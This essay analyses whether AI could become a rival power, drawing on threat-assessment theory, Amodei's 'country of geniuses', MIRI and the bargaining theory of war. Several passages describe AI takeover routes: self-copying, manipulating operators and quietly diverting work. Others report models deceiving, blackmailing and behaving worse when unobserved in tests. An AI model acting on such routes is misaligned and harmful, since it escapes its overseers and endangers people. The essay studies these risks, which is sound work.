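# AI and Robots as a Rival Great Power: The Debate in Strategy and National Security

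## What it means to call AI a rival power

Strategists, officials and AI researchers disagree about who or what the opponent is when a government treats artificial intelligence as a danger to national security. Strategists usually reserve the word "rival" for states, as the British did with Imperial Germany before 1914 and Americans did with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In the 2020s some began to apply the word to AI systems. Others reply that the rival is still a foreign government, now equipped with AI, and a third group thinks "rival" is the wrong word for a technology.

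How governments can respond to AI depends on what kind of rival it is. They deter rival states, bargain with them and sign treaties, and they tax, sue and occasionally break up companies. Beyond trying to switch it off, it is far less clear what a government would do about a hostile program with no capital city or shareholders.

### How strategists judge a rival

A great power is a state strong enough that other strong states must plan around it. A hegemonic threat is an actor that could dominate all the others in the international system. Many great powers never become hegemonic threats, and a large part of a strategist's job is judging which ones might.

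Britain faced that problem with Germany, which had decided in 1897 to build a battle fleet. In *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany*, written for the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, Crowe (1907) asked whether Germany was aiming at hegemony. He reasoned that the danger from a strong neighbour rises with its military power, economic efficiency and ambitions. Strength alone did not settle whether a state was dangerous. Frederick the Great had built Prussia into a great power in the eighteenth century, and had helped to keep it one by joining England against France, the state that then threatened the balance of power. In 1907 Crowe saw German strength alongside a long record of planned conquest, from Silesia to Alsace-Lorraine, and a series of imperial sayings such as "The trident must be in our hand." He admitted that one could easily exaggerate the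 importance of any single saying, and rested his case on the accumulated evidence.

Half a century later the political scientist J. David Singer put much the same reasoning into a formula, which Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces to a paper of 1958:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the threat is zero if either factor is zero. Singer was writing about disarmament and wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat instead ended because the Soviet Union fell, which removed the intent. Defence analysts still use the formula, but its weakness is that both factors are estimates, and intent is much harder to observe than capability. When capability is very large, the formula can produce a very large threat estimate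 that depends on a guess about intent.

To count as a rival power, something must also act as one body. This test tends to go unstated because states so often pass it. Theories of great-power politics commonly treat each state as a single rational actor, though no state quite is one. In Crowe's account of the Morocco crisis of 1905, one official, Friedrich von Holstein, imposed his policy on the Emperor with the Chancellor's support. But once Berlin had settled on that policy, German envoys from Fez to the Algeciras conference worked to carry it out. The government's decisions bound its officials, so their efforts combined. A country's burglars lack that coordination, so they would not be called a great power even if they outnumbered its soldiers.

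Each of these tests is harder to apply to AI than it was to Germany. Capability is the easiest to test, since people can set a system tasks and watch. There is no obvious equivalent of an imperial speech as evidence of intent, because people trained the system to say what it says. It is also an open question whether thousands of copies of one AI model are more like an army or the burglars.

### Five terms

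An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though researchers dispute the exact definition. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It is hypothetical, and much of the strategic argument depends on whether it remains so. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI's effect on geopolitics depends on how the technology develops, and that superintelligence could arrive within a few years and transform geopolitics if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power.

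*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. A *rogue AI* is a system acting outside the control of any person or government. A shopping agent that keeps ordering the wrong groceries is misaligned, but it is not rogue, because its owner can turn it off. In the AI-as-rival argument, misalignment takes the place of hostile intent in Singer's formula. A system that pursues the wrong goal with enough skill could be dangerous even without hatred or a wish to rule.

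### Three claims under one phrase

"AI is a rival power" can mean that a rival state has armed itself with AI, that AI companies hold the kind of power states hold, or that AI systems act for themselves. People switch between these claims, sometimes within a sentence. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024), raises all three. It imagines humans pitted against "a highly AI-enabled state, or against AI itself", as if these were similar cases, though they require quite different evidence.

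The most familiar claim is about states. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) write that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations. On this view, nations are the rivals and AI changes how strong they are. Some proposals about superintelligence also treat states, not the AI, as the rivals. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a deterrence plan in which the United States would threaten rival governments with retaliation against any destabilising AI project.

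The claim about companies has a mild form and a strong one. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, starts from the mild form, which is close to a plain description. Private firms play a leading role at the frontier of AI, so their commercial incentives affect national security. Kissinger and colleagues consider the strong form, in which AI firms might gather "totalizing social, economic, military, and political power", form alliances with one another and take over functions of the state, with digital networks in place of territory. A company may earn more than a small country, but its executives still live under some government's police. To count as a rival power, it would have to be able to defy that government and get away with it.

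In the remaining claim, the AI has its own aims as well as the means to pursue them, and no government or company directs it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article on military automation, distinguishes this from the worry that democracies and autocracies will race to replace soldiers with autonomous systems, and describes AI escaping human control as a more dire scenario.

A rough way to tell the claims apart is to ask who could stop the AI. If a president or a general secretary could, the rival is a state. If a chief executive could, and no government could force them to, the rival is a company. The AI itself is the rival only if nobody could stop it. One case can also turn into another. For example, a government might launch an AI agent against an enemy's networks and then find that it could not recall the agent.

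Evidence for one claim is therefore often no evidence for the next. If a foreign intelligence service uses AI agents to break into a power grid, that shows what a state armed with AI can do, but not whether AI systems have aims of their own.

### From a contest of states to a new kind of actor

In September 2017, Russian president Vladimir Putin said of AI, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Strategists took this as a remark about countries. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* opens with the quotation and then examines which militaries would gain from AI. It covers narrow AI, meaning systems that do one constrained task, such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. It leaves out superintelligence because experts could not agree whether it was near or centuries away.

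On that account AI is an "enabler", closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, and its effect depends on how organisations use it. The article's example is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918 and saw as a way to carry spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a floating airfield and changed naval war. The view that AI is only a technology was present early in the debate, though people sometimes treat it as a late reaction to alarm about superintelligence, and it was compatible with the belief that states would compete fiercely over AI.

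By October 2023 the question had widened. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison asked whether AI would let small groups make deadly viruses, erode nuclear deterrence or break the state's monopoly on mass violence. These questions concern what people might do with AI, but they also asked whether machines with superhuman abilities would threaten humanity's place at the top. Their model was the nuclear age, and Allison (2024), in *National Insecurity of AI*, returned to how strategists thought in the decade after Hiroshima. The comparison helps with the questions about people but gives little help with the one about machines, because strategists never had to consider whether an atomic bomb had goals of its own.

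In the November 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Kissinger and colleagues argue that the balance of power among states has held partly because the players were inherently equal. Severe asymmetry, even between states that adopt AI at different speeds, would make the world far less predictable. If AI were to emerge as "a practically independent political, diplomatic, and military set of entities", they argue, the balance would give way to an "uncharted disequilibrium". They speculate that such entities might never go to war and might divide territory by calculation, since machines have no notion of honour or triumph, at least for now. Or they might value an outcome above individual lives and fight wars of attrition. Human wars end when one side finds the pain intolerable, but an AI with no sense of pain might keep fighting. Kissinger and colleagues think disputes over land are unlikely to provoke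 an AI, but an attack on data centres might.

The passage is conditional throughout. Elsewhere in the essay, the actors are human leaders in what it calls an existential security dilemma, in which whoever obtains superintelligent AI will want to stop anybody else from getting it, will suspect rivals of the same wish, and will put speed and secrecy ahead of safety. The essay says little about how AI would go from serving a state to acting independently, beyond warning that people may cede too much power to machines. So it made the idea respectable among strategists but did little to show that it was likely.

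The old framing survived alongside the new one. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses the language of statehood when he describes a collection of AI systems as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but official language in Washington stayed close to Putin's. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* quotes President Trump's AI Action Plan: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI product releases "national security events", because the latest systems are so good at cyberattacks that companies withhold their best models from the public. The danger he describes comes from what people could do with these systems.

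### Three doctrines about AI's future

People in this debate often seem to talk past each other because they start from different predictions about AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects public statements by experts and sorts them into three groups, mainly by whether the experts expect AI to soon become powerful enough to upset the existing order of states and economies and, if so, whether they expect the people who run it to stay in control.

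Those who answer yes to both hold what the paper calls the dominance doctrine. They argue that at some point AI will do most AI research, so the pace of progress will no longer depend on human researchers. From then on the leader's advantage would grow, because better AI builds better AI faster. The leader would turn this advantage into weapons and defences such as drone swarms, missile shields that undo nuclear deterrence, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. It could then disarm everyone else with little harm to itself, a position known as a decisive strategic advantage. They assume throughout that the AI keeps obeying its operators.

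Proponents of the extinction doctrine accept nearly all of the dominance doctrine but reject its assumption that whoever builds superintelligence will control it. They expect developers to build it before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI act on its operators' goals. Control might fail because a system copies itself onto outside hardware or manipulates the people around it. It might also fail gradually, as organisations hand over one decision after another because competitors have done so. Amadori and colleagues note that many believers in dominance agree that nobody could contain a misaligned superintelligence. They are just more hopeful that someone will solve alignment in time.

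Supporters of the replacement doctrine believe AI will take over some or most human tasks, perhaps greatly disrupting jobs and politics, but that no state will gain the means to subdue all others and humanity will not lose its dominant position. Most also expect slower progress in AI.

The sorting has limits, some of which Amadori and colleagues admit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, fits neatly under dominance, Eliezer Yudkowsky under extinction and Yann LeCun under replacement, but Amodei appears under all three. The paper collects quotations rather than surveying experts, so it doesn't show how many hold each view. Amadori and colleagues also have a stake in the debate. They list addresses at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and they end with a call for urgent international coordination.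 Readers can still use the two questions without sharing their worries.

However, the doctrines are forecasts, and a forecast does not by itself determine who the opponent is. Someone who expects dominance will usually see another state as the rival, but the "first actor" could also be a company, or a small group inside one that uses its AI to seize power at home. Someone who expects extinction may see AI as the rival, but the slow handover of decisions involves no enemy and hardly resembles a contest between powers. Someone who expects replacement can still see China and the United States as rivals in AI, much as industrial states were once rivals in steel.

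### The three positions

The *AI-as-rival view* is that advanced AI systems could themselves become an opponent on the scale of a major state, with capabilities, aims and coordination that no government controls.

In the *state-rivalry view*, the opponent is another state, and AI is its weapon, its resource or the prize the two sides compete for.

On the *technology-not-rival view*, AI is a tool controlled by human institutions, and calling it a rival misdescribes the danger. Some who hold this view also object that calling AI a rival is securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified.

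## The case that AI systems could themselves become a rival power

The best-known version of the AI-as-rival view is in Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine that they are national security adviser to a major state. Around 2027 a new country appears, with 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. They can take ten cognitive actions for every one their neighbours take. The adviser has to tell the head of state how worried to be.

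Amodei thinks a competent official would call his hypothetical country of AI systems "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century", and perhaps the most serious ever. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, noted that Amodei did not say which threat of a century ago he meant, and Quartz interpreted the essay partly as positioning by a company that sells the technology. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed the passage under "AI with nation-state power", which describes the capability fairly but does not specify who would hold that power.

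Amodei also leaves open whether AI itself would be the rival. His adviser worries that the new country might be hostile and able to dominate the world by force. If it is instead a country of mercenaries that follows instructions, terrorists could hire some of its people. A dictator or rogue company might have built it and could use it to overturn the balance of power. Even a peaceful country could cause mass unemployment by being so productive, or destabilise the world by changing it so fast. Only the hostile country would itself be a rival, because in the mercenary and dictator cases the opponent is whoever gives the orders. When Amodei ranks the actors who might seize power with AI, he puts the Chinese Communist Party first and AI companies fourth.

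Five months later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* returned to the image of a country of geniuses, this time with 100 million of them working for an existing nation. That nation could put 10 million on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture, 10 million on weapons research and so on. A nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Because the geniuses are a national asset and the opponent is another nation, the essay does not support the claim that AI itself is the rival.

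### The premises

Amodei's definition of "powerful AI", together with the thought experiment, supplies the argument. Written out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. The AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person could do working remotely, on tasks that last hours, days or weeks.
2. Training such a system takes so much computing power that the same machines, once training ends, can run millions of copies of it.
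3. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
4. The copies can work separately or together, as human colleagues would.
5. Nobody can be confident about what the copies want.

Amodei writes that if such a country chose to take over the world, it would have "a fairly good shot" at it. Because the AI's capability would be enormous and nobody could rule out hostility, Singer's formula would give a large threat estimate even without a prediction that the AI will be hostile.

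To support the premise about ability, Amodei points out that for about a decade, AI systems have become predictably better at nearly every cognitive skill researchers can measure, as developers added computing power and training tasks. AI now also writes much of the code at Anthropic, which speeds up work on the next generation of AI. He thinks powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further off, and says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood". People who quote the line about the century's worst threat tend to omit this caveat.

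The essay is imprecise about speed, describing AI as hundreds of times faster than people and then, in the same sentence, giving the country a tenfold advantage. The difference matters less than it seems because a lot of work involves waiting. If half the time in a weapons project goes to thinking and half to waiting for parts and test results, thinking ten times faster cuts the project to 55% of its original length. Thinking a hundred times faster cuts it to just over 50%. To get it below half, the AI would also have to shorten the waiting. Amodei allows for this in his definition, where he says that the physical world or slow software may hold the AI back.

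Coordination seems to be the premise with the least support. Copies of a model can presumably work together on a project somebody gives them, but a rival power would need them to work together on something nobody assigned. Amodei points out that even competing companies use similar training techniques, which could all fail in the same way, and copies of a single model are more alike still. But a million copies that misread the same tax rule would cause a mess without becoming a rival power. For that, the shared flaw would have to be a goal that the copies could advance together. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems as a group make that less far-fetched than it was in January.

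### Forty-two million workers

Amodei does not say where the figure of 50 million comes from, but a rough calculation lands nearby. Take one million copies at ten times human speed, the low end of both his ranges. Copies don't sleep, so each can run 168 hours a week against a full-time worker's 40:

1,000,000 × 10 × (168 ÷ 40) = 42,000,000

The copies would work as many hours as 42 million full-time people. This figure is very sensitive to the inputs. At 100 times human speed instead of 10, it rises to 420 million. If the 50 million people in the thought experiment are themselves copies working at ten times human speed, it rises to 2.1 billion, more than half the world's workforce.

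All of these figures count work attempted, and some of it will be wrong. Failures greatly reduce the amount of useful work, though this reduction is shrinking quickly. Amodei cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could do about four human hours of work with 50% reliability. If a 40-hour project consists of ten four-hour pieces, each piece independently succeeds half the time, and nobody catches the failures, the whole project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. METR has since put a newer model at 16 hours or more, which on the same crude assumptions raises the project's success rate to about one in six.

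People can catch failures by checking the work, but the number of checkers then limits how much gets done. Suppose a person can check ten hours of AI work in one hour. Checking everything the million copies produce would take 4.2 million full-time staff. With fewer checkers, extra copies would not increase the amount of checked work, because their output would wait in a queue.

| Assumptions | Equivalent full-time workers |
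|---|---|
| One million copies at 10 times human speed | 42 million |
| The same, but half the work fails | 21 million |
| One million people check the work, and nobody uses unchecked work | 10 million |
| The same, and half of what they check fails | 5 million |

AI systems could check each other's work, which would clear the backlog. But this would raise the problem of motives again, because the reviewing system might have the same hidden flaw as the system that produced the work.

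The count can also be too low, because it gives an hour of a genius's work the same weight as an hour of ordinary work. On some scientific problems, no number of competent people can replace one exceptional person, and Amodei assumes that all the copies are exceptional.

Even so, the copies' labour would give the AI power only if it could be turned into weapons, money or a hold over other people, which would require factories, electricity and the cooperation of whoever owns them. Customers would also be renting most of the copies to do work such as fixing software or drafting contracts, so to become a rival, the AI would have to divert hours to its own purposes. It might not need many. If it diverted 1% of the work without anyone noticing, it would have the equivalent of 420,000 full-time desk workers, close to the number of soldiers in the active US Army.

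Amodei says the best possible counterargument is that the AI "geniuses" he imagines have no bodies. He answers that the AIs could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. They could also manipulate people into acting for them, or pay them. Hijacked cars could cause chaos, but they would not hold a city for long. Paying people is the most convincing of these routes, since employees already take instructions from bosses they have never met.

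### What the country wants

Amodei concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could range "from completely pliant and obedient, to strange and alien". This is a significant concession, because completely obedient systems would be their owner's tools rather than a rival. The AI-as-rival view therefore depends on a real chance that their motives would be closer to the alien end of that range.

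Amodei disputes the confident claim that AI will never do anything dangerous unprompted because developers train it to do what people ask. People who make this claim point out that nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner committing murder, since nothing would give it the impulse. Amodei replies that training an AI is more like growing something than building it, and that AI systems have already deceived, schemed and blackmailed in tests.

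Others say that AI will inevitably seek power. Power helps with almost any goal, they reason, so a system trained on enough different goals will learn to gather it, at humanity's expense. Amodei thinks this treats a vague argument about incentives as a proof. He objects that it assumes an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personas from their training text.

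Amodei's own claim is weaker than the power-seeking argument. He expects unpredictable AI systems to develop many odd behaviours, some of which will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might learn rebellion from science fiction. It might conclude that humans deserve extinction for the way they treat animals, or that it is inside a video game which it wins by defeating everyone else. Amodei admits that this may sound far-fetched. But the examples show that an AI could become dangerous without deliberately seeking power, so rebutting the power-seeking argument would not remove the worry.

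But the weaker claim about motives also describes a less formidable rival. Crowe feared Germany because it had pursued its aims for generations and adjusted its methods when they failed. A system that believes it is in a video game might do terrible damage in a week, but it is less clear that it could sustain a campaign against governments that had noticed. Amodei would presumably reply that AI systems must become more coherent over long periods to finish long tasks, so making them capable of such tasks also makes them capable of persistence.

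The adviser also cannot find out just by watching the country. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell during some safety evaluations that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, the model behaved worse.

### Is a data centre a country?

Unlike a country, a collection of AI copies has no territory, citizens or government. The computers it runs on are located in an existing country and use that country's power grid. The operator can delete a copy or make ten thousand more within hours. No cabinet or general staff makes decisions that bind all the copies.

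The reply is that the analogy concerns capability. Amodei wants an official to picture what that many minds of that quality could do, and an official who relaxed because those minds had no flag would miss the point. This works as a reply about assessment, since none of the strategist's tests for a rival requires a flag.

The analogy with a great power helps an adviser judge how much to worry about AI, but it is less useful for recommending a response, because AI lacks the territory, government and citizens that states rely on when they deal with one another. A state can threaten a rival's territory, and the rival has a government that can order everyone else to stop and usually cares what happens to its citizens. The lack of territory is also a weakness for the AI, since local police can walk into a data centre and turn it off, at least until copies are running elsewhere.

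People more worried than Amodei object that his premises don't limit the country of geniuses to 50 million, about the population of South Korea. If AI can design better AI and build more computers to run it, the country could keep growing until human efforts hardly mattered. These critics find the figure suspiciously convenient because it makes the country sound like a challenge that humanity could meet with effort and courage.

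In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues at length that AI systems could become a rival power. MIRI now campaigns for governments to prevent superintelligence. It sees no reason for AI to stop improving at human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and connecting ten times as many chips can provide ten times the computing power. In Go, AI went within about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

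These facts support weaker conclusions than MIRI draws from them. A computer needs vast numbers of switches to produce a single word, so switching speed is a poor measure of speed of thought. The Go programs could practise endlessly against themselves because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, but nobody can practise a war or a coup that way. Still, the facts make a hard limit at the level of the best humans look unlikely, and Amodei's case depends on there being no limit below that level.

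### Deter it, bargain with it or prevent it

People who hold this view disagree most about what to do. MIRI says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". If that forecast is right, "rivalry" hardly applies, since it implies that either side might win. Nobody would be left to deter the superintelligence, so MIRI proposes preventing it from being built, through what it calls a sufficiently aggressive policy response.

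Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, reaches a similar conclusion in a June 2026 essay for Persuasion. He argues that superintelligent systems would be agents with their own objectives, able to overpower a country's security institutions. He wants an international ban and thinks governments could enforce one, because nearly all of the most advanced chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, the machines that make them come from one Dutch company, and satellites can spot the data centres. His plan aims to deter the people who might build superintelligence rather than the AI systems themselves, because he sees no way to control those systems once they exist. Members of the agreement would use sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation against any outsider who tried to build one.

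Miotti takes encouragement from the fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the precedent is less comforting than he suggests. North Korea built a bomb despite the non-proliferation regime, and the world has lived with it because the bomb stays under its owners' control. On Miotti's own account of superintelligence, the world could not tolerate even one failure to stop someone from building it.

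In January 2026 Amodei thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He expected authoritarian countries to carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he saw no way to persuade or compel them to stop. He and Miotti both think that control of chips gives democracies leverage over everyone else, and that this leverage will weaken with time. Amodei would use it to delay China by a few years so that democracies can build powerful AI more carefully, while Miotti would use it to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence. They differ mainly over whether China would ever accept a ban, and neither offers much evidence on that.

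Amodei doubts that the traditional answer to a hostile country, a balance of power, would work against a hostile AI country. Well-behaved AI systems are supposed to hold the bad ones in check, but all of them may derive from a few base models and share their faults, and a small number of hostile copies might obtain weapons that favour the attacker. He is also unsure that nuclear deterrence would work. Powerful AI might find and strike missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over a country through propaganda and surveillance, with no moment at which nuclear retaliation would make sense. Amodei's doubts about deterrence concern a human government armed with AI, but they seem to apply more strongly to an AI acting alone, because it has no cities that retaliation could destroy.

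Amodei puts most of his hope in shaping AI systems as they are developed, which no adviser could do with the citizens of a foreign state. Developers would train the AI on a written statement of good values, inspect its internal workings for signs of deception and monitor it in use, and laws would oblige them to disclose what they find. By June he had added mandatory outside testing for loss of control and other dangers, with a government power to block a model's release, as aviation regulators can with aircraft. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively. All of this has to happen while humans are still in charge, and in that respect he is closer to the advocates of prevention than their disagreement over a ban suggests.

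Zweibelson (2026) treats the question in the most military terms, in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press. He uses "AGI" for what most others call superintelligence, and argues that existing strategic frameworks cannot contain it. He writes that nuclear weapons "do as they are told", whereas an AGI could change its purpose and turn on its operators without their noticing. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" for a single decision-maker that ends up in control of everything, and expects such an entity to eliminate any competitor it foresees. It might do this through what he calls phantasmal war, an attack on a society's shared sense of what is real, in which soldiers would never leave their barracks and the losers might not know they had lost.

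On this account, deterrence could fail even earlier. A nuclear-armed state that saw a rival about to reach AGI might strike first, since that could be its last chance. Zweibelson nevertheless wants the democracies to win the race, preferably by a year or two, so that they have time to handle AGI carefully. He also accepts that they might win and then lose control of it, and he mentions non-proliferation as an alternative. He describes the dilemma fairly but offers little strategy for resolving it. His evidence is also thin. Evidence of a war that nobody can detect is hard to find, and he relies largely on other people's forecasts and his own fictional scenarios.

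These writers give little thought to bargaining. Amodei comes nearest, in a passage about jobs. Economists expect trade to benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, but he suspects this would no longer hold if AI were thousands of times more productive, because even tiny transaction costs could make trading with humans not worthwhile for the AI. A rival in that position would have little reason to make a deal or keep one. Until then, it would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so they would have plenty to offer or withhold. Simon Goldstein, in his model of conflict between humans and AI, starts from the possibility of such a deal and asks what would prevent it.

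## What theories of war predict for conflict between humans and AI

Most disputes between states never become wars, because war harms both sides and a deal lets them avoid that harm. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, asks whether the same would be true of a dispute between people and AI systems. He grants most of the assumptions behind the view of AI as a rival, supposing that AI systems have roughly human abilities, goals that conflict with those of humans, and enough collective power to compete with states. These assumptions alone don't explain why the two sides would fight, since both would lose by it. He concludes that the obstacles that usually prevent opponents from making a deal would be especially strong between humans and AI.

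In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) had already distinguished wars that a state fights using a superintelligence from wars that a superintelligence fights on its own behalf. They proposed a global peace treaty to reduce the risk of both. Goldstein asks why the AI and the humans could not settle with each other, a question Carayannis and Draper left aside.

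### Why rational opponents should settle

He borrows the bargaining model of war, which starts from a puzzle that Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils it ends with. Fearon imagines two people who can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it, paying $20 each for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31.

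In Goldstein's version, war destroys part of what the sides are fighting over. Call the sides A and B and let the pot be worth 1. A wins a war with probability *p*, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a share *d* of the pot. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. Neither side will accept less than its war is worth, so the deals that both prefer to fighting are those in which

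*p*(1 − *d*) ≤ A's share ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

If A has an even chance of winning a war against B, and the war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, A will accept no less than 40% of it in a settlement and B will concede up to 60%.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, writes the upper limit as *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*, which comes to the same thing and shows that the range is always exactly *d* wide. The two sides are haggling over whatever the war would have destroyed. Fearon's limits match these if each side's cost of fighting is *d* times its own chance of winning. (Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), apparently by mistake, since that is what war is worth to B. It would put both limits at 0.4 in this example. His argument only needs the range to exist, so it survives.)

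In the model, peace means a deal that beats war for both sides, but such a deal can still be very bad for the weaker one. If humanity had a one in ten chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of what was at stake, humanity would accept as little as 8% of the total and could get at most 28%.

### Disagreement about who would win

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about *p*. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. With *d* still at 0.2, A expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a war and will not accept less. B expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so it will not let A have more than 0.52, and no deal satisfies both.

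The disagreement has to be fairly large. A's estimate of its own chance must exceed B's estimate of A's chance by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 0.25 here. The more a war would destroy, the more the two sides can disagree and still settle. If it would destroy half the pot, they could agree to an even split even if each were certain of victory.

Goldstein gives many reasons why a war between humans and AI would be hard to forecast. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into its chance of winning a war. The two sides might fight over control of computer networks, and there is little experience with that kind of fighting. Some human weapons, such as nerve gas, might not harm machines. AI systems also find strategies that their designers did not foresee, and they may behave differently outside tests. Finally, human enemies have often fought each other before, but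 humans and AI have not.

For these reasons, nobody could be sure who would win, but two equally uncertain opponents might both judge the odds to be even and make a deal. Goldstein recognises this, and adds that humans and AI may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He also expects people to be overconfident, because many doubt that software could be an opponent at all. A government that put its chance of winning at 1 would demand 0.8 of the pot. An AI would concede that much only if it put its own chance at 0.25 or less.

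Fearon's account of disagreement is stricter. Rational opponents know that each outcome has only one true probability, so if their estimates differ, they have reason to share what they know. But each side knows things the other does not and has a motive to lie about them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and a better idea of how good its own army was. The Russians would not have believed a Japanese boast, and Japan would have spoiled its war plan by explaining it.

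An AI could face the same problem as Japan. People might think it was bluffing if it claimed that it could shut down a power grid, but if it proved the claim by revealing the flaw it planned to exploit, engineers would fix the flaw.

Powell doubts that missing information explains as much about war as theorists have claimed. Each side learns about the other by fighting, so ignorance is a poor explanation for wars that last many years. Sometimes more information makes war more likely. Britain was unsure in the 1930s how much Hitler wanted, and it fought once it had become fairly sure that he wanted more than it was willing to give. Similarly, if a misaligned AI wanted something that people would never concede, learning this would not reassure them.

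Such a model is also limited as a forecasting tool. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Researchers can use the model to identify what would make war between humans and AI more likely, but not to estimate its probability.

### Power shifts and preventive war

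Opponents who agree about each side's chance of winning may still fight if those chances are about to change. Goldstein thinks such a power shift would make bargaining between humans and AI especially difficult, because people can expect AI to become much stronger.

Suppose humanity and an AI divide a pot worth 1 in each of two years. War would destroy a fifth of both pots, and whoever wins a war in the first year keeps what is left of both. Humanity has a 0.9 chance of winning now but will have only a 0.1 chance next year. War now is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to humanity. The AI can offer at most this year's whole pot to prevent it. Next year the AI will be the stronger side and will not accept less than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which leaves humanity at most 0.28, or 0.08 if the AI bargains hard. Peace is therefore worth between 1.08 and 1.28 to humanity, which is less than 1.44, so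 humanity does better to attack now. The AI would be willing to promise more, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise.

| Humanity's chance of winning | War now | Peace if the AI bargains hard | Best credible peace | Humanity's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, falling to 0.1 | 1.44 | 1.08 | 1.28 | War |
| 0.5, falling to 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.36 | Peace |

The lower row ends in peace only because the game stops after two years. Humanity accepts peace because it gets the whole of the first pot, but this one-off gain matters less the longer the game lasts. If a new pot arrived every year and humanity valued them all equally, war would be worth 0.4 a year, while peace would be worth at most 0.36 a year after the first. War would then be the better choice over any period longer than 16 years. Powell shows that when the game has no end and both sides are patient enough,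 any one-off shift in power larger than *d*/(1 − *d*) leads to war. With *d* at 0.2, the threshold is 0.25, and the 0.3 fall in humanity's chance of winning in the lower row exceeds it.

Strategists call this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian's claim that the growth of Athenian power, and Sparta's fear of it, made the Peloponnesian War inevitable. In a conflict with AI, humanity would be in Sparta's position, as the established power facing a rising one. If the declining side attacks before the shift in power happens, the conflict is called a preventive war. Goldstein's examples include Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and, according to some historians, Germany's decision to fight in 1914 before Russia grew stronger.

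Goldstein expects large shifts in power because AI improves predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may come to improve themselves. The speed of a shift matters as well as its size, because a rapid shift leaves the declining side less time to find allies or reach an accommodation. How fast AI is approaching the power of a state is a separate, empirical question.

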